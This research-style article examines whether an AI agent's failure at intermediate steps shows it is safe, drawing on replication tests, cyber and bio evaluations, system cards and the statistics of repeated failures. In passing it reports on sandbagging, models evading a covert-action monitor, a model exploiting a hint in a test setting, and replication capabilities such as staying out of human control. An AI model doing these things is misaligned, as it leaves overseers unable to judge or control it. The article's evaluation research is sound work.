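# Inferring safety from an AI agent's failure on intermediate task steps

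## The argument from a failed step to a safe system

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can act over many steps towards a goal. AI developers and government institutes test whether agents can carry out dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, or obtaining money and servers and running copies of themselves without human help. An agent often completes many of the steps in such a task but then fails at a practical one, such as opening an account or keeping a server running. Evaluators have often concluded from this kind of failure that the system is safe for now.

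A harmless project from 2025 followed the same course. Four agents in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents pursue open-ended goals with their own computers and internet access, chose to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, they wrote the story, made the slides, website and sign-up form, found a host and publicised the date, but could not get a venue. They sent eight emails to venues in 26 days. One negotiation ended at a price of $7,500, which exceeded even the budget one of the agents had made up. A library did not reply, and the agents could not phone it. They tried to open accounts with telephone services, but some sign-ups required a phone number or proof of identity, and most of the agents could not solve CAPTCHAs. A bystander in the public chat offered to make the call. The organisers eventually told the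 agents to stop searching and pick a park, and 23 people came.

Evaluators use several terms to describe runs like this. The *scaffold* is the software around the model: it sends the model the goal and a list of possible actions, runs whichever action the model picks, adds the result to the record and prompts the model for the next one. A *milestone* is a defined intermediate point in a task, such as a working website, which evaluators use to score partial progress. The *bottleneck step* is the one where the agent fails most often, which limits its overall success. Here it was the venue. *End-to-end success* means completing the whole task without help. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model's best performance through prompting, tools, scaffolds, training or larger budgets. Giving the four agents a telephone would have counted as elicitation.

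An agent can score much higher on milestones than on end-to-end success. On XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 long office and computing tasks with about 27 checkpoints each, the best agent earned 54.8% of the available partial credit but finished 20.6% of the tasks.

### Five premises

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Reasoning from a stalled agent to a safe system is one kind of *inability argument*, which holds that a system is too weak to cause the harm in question. Written out, it needs five premises:

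1. The harm requires the step.
2. The agent failed the step in the test.
3. The failure shows that the agent is unable to do the step, and does not come from a poor test.
4. Nobody else will supply the step, and no other route avoids it.
5. All this will stay true while the system is in use.

The standard structure for inability arguments in *Safety Cases* (2024) is similar to this list. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, identifies strategies for causing harm and designs proxy tasks for them. These are safe tasks chosen so that a system that cannot do them cannot carry out the strategy either. The developer has to show that the system fails the proxy tasks even after training on them, that such training brings out what the system can do, that the system will stay incapable during deployment, and that the red team is about as good as real attackers at finding strategies. For the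 strategy of surviving and replicating profitably on the internet, one example of a proxy task is setting up an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. This example also shows why the argument should have a separate premise about help from other people, since a person could open the account and give the system the password.

Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. Showing that the harm requires the step takes knowledge of how the harm comes about, from past incidents and from experts, and no test of an agent can supply this. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, started from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and drew up seven typical attack chains. They then used breach investigations and experts' cost estimates, which they call subjective, to look for bottlenecks,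 meaning stages that present serious hurdles to an attacker. However, a stage can be costly without being necessary to the attack. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, add that some attack methods are kept out of the public record for national security reasons, so a list of known routes may have gaps.

Logs show where a run stopped, but the run may have gone wrong earlier. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs back to the point where the error entered. The median was 18% of the way through, and the visible symptom typically came much later. In 37 of 88 runs, they placed the origin before the step that human annotators had marked as decisive. They used a language model to do the tracing, so any single placement could be wrong. Other runs stop before the step or bypass it. The failure analysis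 in *OSWorld 2.0* therefore labels an agent "blocked" by a difficulty only if the agent reached it and failed because of it, and "untested" if the agent stopped earlier for an unrelated reason or took a shortcut past it. An untested step is no evidence of inability. Even correctly located failures only put a statistical upper limit on the agent's success rate, and that limit is still high after a few attempts.

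To separate inability from a poor test, evaluators have to change the test and see whether the failure persists. In one set of 58 failed runs, Wang and colleagues found 26 in which the model provider's content filter had crashed the run and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. (This count comes from a text search of the raw logs and does not depend on the language model's judgement.) A limit on the number of actions can also cause many failures. On the web-browsing tasks of *Odysseys* (2026), raising the limit from 100 steps to 200 increased one model's rate of perfect completion from 44.5% to 76.5%. Goemans and colleagues ask evaluators to keep improving prompts, tools, scaffold and training until the gains diminish, and to let outsiders review the transcripts. They also list sandbagging, in which a system deliberately underperforms, and more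 effort of the same kind may not help against it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that tests of behaviour give no upper bound on what a system can do unless the system cooperates.

Whether anyone will supply the missing step depends on who is using the system. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* compares an actor's resources, such as money, expertise, premises, accounts and staff, to a ladder with some rungs already in place. AI adds some of the missing rungs. The agent may fail at a step that a criminal organisation completed years ago, so the same failed test could be evidence of safety when the user is a novice but not when the user is that organisation. Studies of people working with the system can help test the premise that no one will supply the step, as can red teams that look for a way round it. In June 2026, for example, agents in the AI Village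 again organised an event in San Francisco. According to the machine-written summary in AI Digest's *Village Echoes*, an experienced human organiser offered them two venues on the first day and signed the rental agreement herself.

The last premise, that nothing will change during use, needs evidence from after the test, such as results from successive models and monitoring after release. It also needs control over the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), because anyone with a copy can train it further. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rest on inability, and that systems will eventually cross dangerous thresholds if capabilities keep accelerating. Developers would then need a different argument for safety.

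### The case for the inference

The core of the inference is still sound. Goemans and colleagues built their template on inability because they regard it as the simplest and best understood argument that a system will not behave in a certain way.

The argument rests partly on elementary probability. If a task has several necessary steps, the chance of completing the task cannot exceed the chance of completing any one of them. An agent that gets through one necessary step 2% of the time will complete the task at most 2% of the time, even if it does everything else perfectly. This holds however the steps depend on one another. An evaluator who has properly established that the agent cannot do one necessary step does not need to estimate its success on the others.

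Failure on an easier task can also support the inference, because an agent that fails it is less likely to manage a harder one. Evaluators can choose the easier task deliberately, as Kinniment, Sato and colleagues did for autonomous replication in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. Goemans and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole scenarios. If a system cannot help with the least demanding route to harm in testing, the more demanding routes are unlikely to be a concern.

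How much a failure should count depends on how often a capable agent would fail the same test. Suppose an agent able to do the dangerous task would fail the easier one 5% of the time, and an agent unable to do it would fail 70% of the time. One failure then divides the odds that the agent is capable by fourteen. Now suppose the test has a short time limit and a browser tool that breaks, so that capable agents fail it half the time while incapable agents still fail 70% of the time. One failure then cuts the odds by less than a third.

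"Easier" also has to mean easier for an agent. *OSWorld 2.0* found that tasks people find easy are often still hard for agents, and the AI Village agents could write a story and build a website but could not pick out traffic lights in a picture. An evaluator who ranks tasks by human difficulty may mistake a specific weakness for a general one.

The inference is strongest when the system is far below the level of concern. *Safety Cases* calls this a margin of safety and proposes measuring it with component tasks and easier versions of the dangerous task. It rates the argument as strong when the margin is large enough that the system would stay harmless even with a better scaffold. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) are more pessimistic in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, arguing that evaluations establish lower bounds on capability and never upper bounds,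 because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached its limit. The disagreement hardly matters for a very weak model, since nobody expects better prompting to turn it into a competent attacker, but it matters a great deal for an agent that completes most of a dangerous task and stalls near the end.

### Ten steps, two patterns

An abstract example shows why such an agent is a special case. If a task has ten necessary steps and they are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the chance of success at another, then the chance of completing the task is the product of the ten chances. Raising the chance of success at one step from *p* to *q* therefore multiplies the total by *q*/*p*.

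| Success rates of the steps | Whole task | Change to one step | Whole task afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 95%, one at 2% | 1.3% | 2% to 80% | 50% |
| Ten at 60% | 0.6% | 60% to 95% | 1.0% |

An evaluator who looked only at end-to-end success could hardly tell these two agents apart, since a hundred runs of either might well produce one success or none. Yet a better tool at the first agent's weak step, or a person who helps there, makes that agent forty times as successful. Improving one step makes the second agent only about 1.6 times as successful, and even a perfect tenth step would leave its success rate at 1%. To succeed half of the time, it would need a success rate of about 93% on every step.

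So the same low total can be fragile or robust, and only the scores for the separate steps show which. The agent with one obvious bottleneck provides theSimplest argument for inability, but a single repair can undo that inability. The other agent's low total is robust to a single repair but not to a better model. If a new version raised its success rate on all ten steps from 60% to 80%, the total would rise from 0.6% to 11%.

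Real steps are not independent, and the product of their success rates can be too low or too high. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplied estimates for the phases of a cyberattack and got 0.084, while an estimate of the same quantity from test evidence on the full chain was 0.60, about seven times as high. The paper does not resolve the discrepancy. The product can also be too high, because a step that an agent passes on its own may be harder inside the full task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two models the same task at two lengths and found in four experiments that they did the early steps less accurately when more steps were to follow. Most of the effect on one model, and about half on the other, came from the longer lists in the prompt. Compounding over time has a similar problem. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025)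 proposed that agents fail at a roughly constant rate, so that a 50% chance of doing Monday's work means a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Zhao reports that Ord, who wrote that paper, has since given up the constant rate. The ten-step figures therefore help show how patterns differ, but they are a poor way to predict what a particular agent will achieve.

### Unable in this setup, and safe

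A test covers only what the agent can do now, in one setup, whereas the claim that the system is safe covers everyone who may use it, with whatever tools they have, for as long as they can use it. Evaluators who infer safety from a failed step without comment assume all five premises.

The test setup is the detail most easily left out. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, argue that a claim about a model's capabilities that omits the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts they audited, from papers that evaluate language models, still state their conclusions about "AI" in general. Shortfalls in a setup can also compound, as steps do. In their illustration, if nine aspects of a test each retain 95% of a model's performance, 63% of it remains, and if each retains 90%, 39% remains. They note that real shortfalls interact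 and can compensate for one another. Readers also cannot assume a default setup, because evaluators do not share one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systematic evaluations of agents' reliability as limited and lacking standardisation.

Even a perfect setup would show only what the agent can do by itself. In 2025, 26 days of evidence fairly supported the conclusion that the AI Village's agents could not book a venue. Inferring that no event would take place would have been wrong, because the task did not require a booked venue and a park was free.

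## Published evaluations that used the argument

### Twelve tasks in 2023

In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues on the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, now a separate non-profit called METR, tested whether agents built on GPT-4 and Claude could replicate autonomously. They split this ability into four parts: making money, using money to get computing power, installing the model and its scaffold on new machines, and noticing when a strategy has failed and trying another. They did not require an agent to steal its own weights from its developer, because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful if somebody else had already leaked or stolen the weights.

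The evaluators built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude, and gave each of them twelve tasks, for a total of 48 runs. The easiest task was to find a password in a file system. Others were to make a phone call through an online service and to set up a language model on a rented server. The hardest included a phishing attack on a student who had agreed to take part, for which the evaluators intercepted the emails and simulated the replies. When a model refused on ethical grounds, the evaluators edited out the refusal and let the model continue, because they were measuring ability, not willingness. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made plausible plans and carried out many individual steps, but consistently failed to overcome difficulties in complex tasks.

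In one run, the Claude agent had to make its scaffold restart after a crash. It installed a scheduling tool and wrote a restart script, but guessed the scaffold's location incorrectly. It then tested the script with a command that would have shut down its own scaffold if the real one had been running on that machine. In the phishing run, a GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions before it stalled while signing up for web hosting. A security check deterred it at one provider, and at another it kept clicking the wrong part of the page. A hosting account would not have saved the attempt, although the end of the log makes hosting look like the bottleneck. The agent had already researched a different person with the same name, and its imitation of the university's login page was too poor for the run to count as a full success.

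The study's conclusion depends on how Kinniment and colleagues chose the tasks. They were "fairly confident" that any agent able to replicate in messy real conditions could solve most or all of the twelve. If so, an agent that fails most of them cannot replicate, even if replication never involves phishing or counting the dogs in a photograph, which are two of the tasks. Failing many tasks is much stronger evidence than failing one, since "most or all" allows for a few failures. An agent that passes each task nine times in ten would fail half the suite or more only about once in 2,000 attempts if its failures were independent. They would not be independent if every task began with opening an online account, which the agents often could not do. The team therefore supplied account credentials for most tasks and chose tasks with different obstacles.

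The argument's weak point is the "fairly confident" premise that an agent capable of replication would pass the tasks. No such agent existed in 2023, so nobody could check this. The premise was an expert judgement, though a reasonable one, given how far the tested agents were from managing the harder tasks.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their agents were "far from capable" of autonomous replication, but also wrote that the tests "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model". Both statements can be true because the conclusion covers only the four agents tested, and other people could combine the underlying models with different scaffolds and tools. The study's only claim beyond its own agents was that casual users of these versions of GPT-4 and Claude were highly unlikely to come close to the threshold unless they could fine-tune the models (train them further on chosen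 examples). That claim does not cover the developers, anyone who stole the weights, or later models.

They gave three reasons why later agents might do better: scaffolds could improve quickly because few people had worked on them, fine-tuning could add skills, and models would get larger. They did not think the tests gave good assurance about a next generation trained with, for example, 100 times the effective computing power, unless evaluators tested again during training. Their evidence on fine-tuning came from two agents that used the same scaffold, one with an early version of GPT-4 and the other with the released version, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to be more helpful and less harmful. The agent with the released version completed three more tasks. They called this a possible example of fine-tuning adding skills, but a difference of three tasks in a suite of twelve is weak evidence.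 If the effect is real, a developer that tests an early version of a model may underestimate the abilities of the version it later releases.

### Replication split into parts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, designed its replication tests differently. AISI's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, adapts fault tree analysis, an engineering method that works backwards from an accident to the events that would have to combine to cause it. AISI worked backwards from replication and arrived at four capabilities that an agent would need:

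- obtaining the model's weights from the place where its developer keeps them
- getting money or computing power
- copying itself onto new machines and running there
- keeping its access to those machines and staying out of human control for long periods

It then divided each capability further into pieces small enough to test, which produced 86 tasks in 20 families. AISI ran the tasks in an isolated environment and, where it could, used simulated versions of outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers.

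AISI's tasks are meant to be parts of replication, whereas the 2023 tasks were easier than replication, so a single failure on AISI's tasks can count for much more. AISI wrote that, given its breakdown of replication, "if models can't perform all these tasks, they likely can't autonomously replicate". This could refer to models that fail every task or to models that fail at least one. The second reading fits better because AISI calls all four capabilities necessary and attributes the models' inability to replicate to "a few key tasks". AISI did not claim that a model that passes every task can replicate, and such a model might still be unable to put the parts together.

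AISI reported its results as pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts at a task succeeds. If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)^10

A pass@10 above 50% therefore requires a success rate of only about 6.7% per attempt, and a 20% rate gives a pass@10 of 89%. The best model in the study had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when AISI counted only the hardest variant of each. AISI says the latest models reliably succeed at many of the core subtasks, but these two counts cannot show reliability, because a model that usually fails can still have a pass@10 above 50%.

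Pass@10 is still a better measure for an inability argument than the success rate of single attempts. An agent that rents servers can often easily try again, so the evaluator wants to know whether it ever succeeds. Pass@10 makes less sense for a step where one failure locks the account or alerts somebody, because the agent may not get ten attempts.

The models did best on tasks with a well-defined interface, such as a cloud provider's website or a cryptocurrency transaction. They had some success in persuading simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at a simulated version of the identity checks that banks run on customers. They also struggled to set up robust, lasting copies of an agent from scratch and to get past realistic protections around model weights. Some failures had causes other than inability, such as models avoiding tasks that they appeared able to do. AISI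 concluded that the identity check would be a significant barrier to using the traditional financial system "without human enablers". It also expected later models to score substantially better on this test, because image generators had improved since it ran the tests.

How much a failed part proves depends on whether replication requires that part. Kinniment and colleagues left out the theft of weights because somebody else might do it, but AISI counts it among the four necessary capabilities. Failing to steal a model's weights is evidence against replication if the developer keeps them secret and well guarded, but not if anyone can download them. The identity check raises a similar problem. Failing it blocks access to banks, but the same models could handle cryptocurrency, so they might still be able to pay for servers another way.

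AISI described its results as evidence for safety cases based on inability. It had already worked with outside researchers on what such a case should look like.

### The argument as a safety case

The cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues starts from the claim that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test a claim that broad, so the developer replaces it step by step with narrower claims until test results can support them.

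The developer begins by listing *risk models*, each of which names an attacker, a kind of attack and a target. In the paper's main example, an AI system helps a person with technical knowledge but no security expertise match a cybersecurity apprentice's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses proxy tasks for each risk model, in this case capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The developer sets a score threshold for each set of challenges, ideally by having real non-experts and apprentices attempt it without AI. Finally, the developer chooses *evaluation setups*, since an agent working alone, an agent supervised by a person and a person asking a chatbot for advice may get different results on the same challenge. If the system scores below the threshold in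 every setup, the developer concludes that it cannot raise the non-expert to the apprentice's level.

Two kinds of reasoning connect these claims. Decomposition splits a claim into parts and needs a further claim that the parts cover the whole. Substitution replaces a claim with a similar one, such as "the system is bad at finding weaknesses" with "the system failed this set of challenges", and needs a further claim that the original holds if the replacement does. The template requires the developer to write down these further claims and list what could defeat them.

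Some of the defeaters that Goemans and colleagues list concern people rather than models. A company that wants to release a system has an incentive to pick tasks that the system performs badly. Outsiders may find better prompts or scaffolds and keep them secret. A state could train a model on its own private collection of software flaws, which the evaluator cannot do. For the last two, Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the threshold low enough that some improvement after the test would not matter. They see no test that a developer could run in advance for new kinds of attack, so their template relies on watching for such attacks after release and taking the system offline if they appear, which is not possible if the developer has published the weights.

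AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* says that evaluators implicitly make this argument whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe. AISI considers the argument good for systems with low enough capabilities, but warns that confidence in it should decrease as results approach the threshold.

For example, suppose the threshold is 60 points and better elicitation might add up to 15 points to any score. A model that scored 20 would reach at most 35, still far below the threshold, but a model that scored 50 might reach 65, so the same uncertainty could change the conclusion. AISI names other doubts that matter more as scores approach the threshold: whether the tests measure the dangerous capability, whether the threshold is in the right place, and whether the system is deliberately underperforming. The last doubt also grows with capability, because a more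 capable system is more likely to be able to underperform without anyone noticing. AISI expects developers of more capable systems to argue from safeguards as well, though it thinks such arguments will usually still contain some claims about inability.

### What developers could no longer rule out

In early 2025 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which develops tests of safeguards, predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported his prediction and the views of Lawrence Chan of METR, who co-wrote the 2023 study. Chan expected companies to stop arguing that an AI cannot do dangerous things and start arguing that it cannot do them while people are watching it very closely. He thought the field was "not at all" ready for this change.

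Readers can check the prediction against the system cards that companies publish with new models. OpenAI and Anthropic define levels of dangerous capability in advance and promise stronger safeguards at each level, so they have to state which levels a new model has not reached.

Both companies gave up the argument for the lower level of biological risk within months. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model gave enough help with weapons to require its next set of protections, ASL-3. Anthropic applied those protections, explaining that its policy allowed a higher standard than it was sure the model needed, and ruled out the need for anything stronger. OpenAI likewise applied the safeguards for its High level to its main GPT-5 model as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model met its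 definition of that level, which is being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

These decisions reversed the burden of proof. The companies added safeguards because tests had not shown their models to be harmless, whereas a company that relies on inability releases a model because tests have not shown it to be dangerous. Neither company said that its model had definitely reached the level in question, so the statements show only that the inability argument had become too weak to use, not that the models were dangerous.

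By the following summer OpenAI was having the same difficulty with cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, treats three new models as High in both cybersecurity and biology, and states that none reached High in AI self-improvement. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out the next level, Critical, for an unreleased model called Astra. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

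In this case OpenAI had direct evidence of success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that company experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser and standard research tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Checking for missing protections after a success is as important as checking for broken tools after a failure.

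Irregular, an outside security firm, saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target in its own tests, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in one of the firm's test suites. Those seven failures alone could have supported an inability argument, but they could not outweigh Astra's success on a real browser. One properly checked success shows that a model can do something, even if it fails on other targets. OpenAI's case for releasing Astra therefore rested on safeguards, including training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its reasoning and actions, and limiting access to its most advanced cyber capabilities. On one set of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor.

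Shlegeris's prediction therefore came true for some thresholds within the year he gave, and for another somewhat later. But when a company could no longer use the argument for one level of capability, it used the argument for the next level up.

### Where developers still argue from failure

The argument also appears at these higher levels in the same September system cards. OpenAI tests for Critical capability in biology by asking a model to predict the results of laboratory experiments, most of them unpublished. It treats the tests as stand-ins for skills that someone could misuse to design something dangerous. The table gives Astra's best published score on each of the four current tests.

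| What the model has to predict | Astra's best score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Whether variants of a virus used in gene therapy assemble properly | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How well certain animal viruses enter cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations appear as a virus of bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra missed all four thresholds, most by a wide margin. However, OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and says that three were difficult to set. It based those three partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It says only that low performance on the protein test "may indicate limited Critical capabilities".

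A low score can be poor evidence of inability, as a test that OpenAI was retiring shows. The model had to pick out which of several designed proteins would bind to a target. Astra scored 0.0%, against an earlier threshold of 30%, while its predecessor had scored 7.6%. Judged by these scores, Astra would be the weaker model, but it was stronger on many other tests. OpenAI doubted the test for a different reason, because some unfinished versions of the model had found a hint about the number of correct answers in the name of a software setting.

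Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, treats the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It says the model falls short of the next level, CB-2, at which it could stand in for the few world-leading specialists needed to develop new ones. Anthropic based this conclusion on what it called disqualifying weaknesses that experts had found while working with the model, not on failed automated tests. The model seldom had new ideas, went along with a user's poor framing of a problem, sometimes misreported the findings of papers it cited, and presented guesses as firm estimates. On each of the two automated tests relevant to CB-2, which the company describes as necessary but insufficient indicators, Mythos 5.1 exceeded at least one of the company's marks for notable capability.

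Anthropic and OpenAI both use versions of a test from Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, on whether variants of the gene-therapy virus assemble, but they set different thresholds. Anthropic considers a model notably capable if it does better than a simple use of a freely available protein model. OpenAI cites a baseline of 0.288 for that protein model on its own version of the test and sets its threshold at 0.600, so Astra's 0.528 is far above the baseline but below the threshold. A "below threshold" result therefore reflects the company's choice of threshold as much as the model's capability. The models' scores cannot be compared directly because the data and scoring differ.

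Anthropic's evidence on CB-2 is also mixed. Of three chemistry experts, two rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's and the third gave it zero. In another exercise, two specialists in plant disease and three generalist biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely made up for their lack of expertise, though specialists kept a modest edge in spotting technical details. These results are compatible with its conclusion because CB-2 concerns the world's leading specialists, but the conclusion therefore depends on a distinction between very good and exceptional scientists.

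When the company tested whether the weaknesses would persist, better prompts and scaffolds reduced some of them, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort". It also noted that the experts had mostly used a version without the usual safety training, and that the faults may be worse in that version. This modestly lowered its confidence, and it restricted access to some biological research capabilities even though it had judged the model below the threshold.

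Anthropic has changed the kind of failure it relies on when assessing whether its models can do AI research. Recent models had beaten the best human results on many of its automated tests, so it stopped running them. It thought Mythos 5.1 could not replace its researchers mainly because its staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to doing so. The model stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and repeated actions that were not working. Unlike most tests, these observations come from real work, but outsiders cannot repeat them, and the system card does not quote the examples.

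Anthropic also used CoBench, a test with the same logic as the twelve tasks of 2023. The model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic believes that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored less. It also scored slightly lower than Claude Opus 5, an earlier model that staff found somewhat less useful for such work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have run shorter investigations within the same budget, though it doubts that this changed the score much. OpenAI has a comparable test with 41 real bugs from its research experiments. Astra solved 78% of them, below the company's indicative threshold for High capability in self-improvement.

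Inability claims also appear in arguments that rest mainly on other grounds, as AISI had expected. Anthropic's case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own initiative includes the claim that they are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. In one test of covert action, Mythos 5.1 went undetected in up to 22% of attempts, while an earlier model, Mythos Preview, reached 15% against an older monitor. Anthropic judged that its claim was not significantly weaker than before, partly because it had since adopted a stronger monitor. The claim then becomes that the model does not succeed often enough against a particular monitor, rather than that it cannot act covertly.

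METR, which began this line of work as ARC Evals, assessed Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic before its release. It had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few of its own tests, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than the public Claude models at speeding up the training of a small language model. It remained below expert level on the tests that needed the most judgement, which covered open-ended research and judging conceptual arguments. METR concluded that the model probably could not be relied on to carry out frontier research projects lasting several weeks entirely by itself. In 2023, METR had based its negative conclusion on agents' failure to sign up for web hosting.

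## What failed attempts at each milestone can prove

The 2023 tests of autonomous replication gave each agent one attempt at each of twelve tasks. An evaluator who wants to infer safety from failure at one bottleneck step has to test the agent on that step repeatedly. A standard formula then gives the strength of the evidence.

### Ten failures at one step

Suppose that an agent passes a step with probability *p* on each try, independently of its other tries. It then fails *n* tries in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A long row of failures would be very unlikely if *p* were high, so an evaluator who sees one can rule out high values. At 95% confidence, the evaluator rules out every value of *p* that would produce the row of failures less than 5% of the time. The highest value left is

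1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this limit for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. They warn against concluding from such a trial that the treatment is harmless.

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

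Ten failures are therefore consistent with a success rate of 26%. An agent with that rate would have a 95% chance of passing the step at least once in ten more tries. The error bars in many papers don't help here because they are calculated from the spread of the results. Ten identical results have no spread, so this method would give a success rate of exactly zero with no margin of error. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval for small tests. After ten failures, the upper limit of the Wilson interval is about 28%.

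The limit is the worst case consistent with the record, and the true success rate may be far lower. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian about METR's data, in which agents attempt the same task several times. In 83% of these sets of runs, the agent always passed or always failed, whereas the figure would be about 60% if the runs were independent. Agents' results seem to depend more on the task than on luck, so an agent that has failed a task ten times probably has a success rate well below 26% on that task. But the same finding makes the ten failures weaker evidence about other versions of the step, such as another company's sign-up page.

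Repeating a test is also an inefficient way to strengthen it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two ways of looking for harmful behaviour. The first is a skilled procedure that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails once, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. The second is a fixed list of prompts, each of which draws harmful output 0.1% of the time from a dangerous model and 0.05% of the time from an acceptable one. An evaluator would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful answer to get the same evidence. The rates are illustrative, but they show why the quality of the test matters so much when the evaluator can do only ten runs. Kaur adds that even a large number of clean results is almost no evidence about whether the model could produce the harmful output under another elicitation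 method.

### Multiplying the milestones

For a long task, even 299 complete runs may cost more than an evaluator can spend. In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed testing the task in pieces instead. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, set out how this *milestone method* works. The evaluator divides the task into milestones that the agent has to pass in a fixed order. For each milestone, the evaluator sets up a *prepared state*, in which the files, accounts and message history look as if the agent had already passed all the earlier ones. The agent then makes several attempts from each prepared state, and the evaluator multiplies the success rates:

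P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

Here P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance that the agent passes the second milestone once it has passed the first. Phuong and colleagues built their prepared states from solutions written by people, while Højmark and colleagues mostly used the agents' own successful runs.

The method makes better use of a limited number of runs. Suppose an agent passes each of a task's two milestones 5% of the time, so it completes the task once in 400 runs on average. If the evaluator runs the whole task 100 times, about 95 runs fail at the first milestone and provide no data on the second. There is a 78% chance that no run succeeds, which would make the estimate zero. If the evaluator instead runs each half of the task 100 times, each half yields about five successes, and the product of the two success rates will usually be somewhere near the true value.

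Højmark and colleagues prove that this advantage is general. With *N* runs, the variance of the end-to-end estimate, divided by the square of the true rate *p*, is (1/*p* − 1)/*N*. For the milestone estimate, it is approximately the sum of (1/*p*ᵢ − 1)/*N* over the milestones. In the example, these are 399/*N* and 38/*N*, so the milestone method reduces the variance to about a tenth. The sum never exceeds the end-to-end figure as long as the task's success rate is the product of the milestones' rates.

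But if the agent fails every attempt at some milestone, the simple product is zero. To avoid this, Phuong and colleagues first assumed that every success rate between 0 and 100% was equally likely, then updated that assumption with the results. After ten failures in ten attempts, the average estimate of the success rate for a milestone is one in twelve, so the product of several such estimates is small but not zero. On "Implement paper", a task with four milestones, two of Google's Gemini models failed all ten unaided attempts at every milestone. The published upper bound on the chance of completing the task in one run was below one in 2,700.

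Forty failures at a single step would only lower the bound to about 7%. The combined bound is lower almost entirely because it multiplies the bounds for the four milestones, so it depends on the assumption that the agent has to pass these milestones, in this order, to finish the task.

### Routes outside the milestones

Højmark and colleagues tested the assumption on ten harmless tasks chosen to be highly sequential, each with two to eight milestones. In one, the agent followed a trail of puzzles through a series of folders. Others involved repairing a program or calculating with data from a file. Agents built on GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 made 100 complete runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone, so the team could compare the milestone estimate with the agents' actual success rate.

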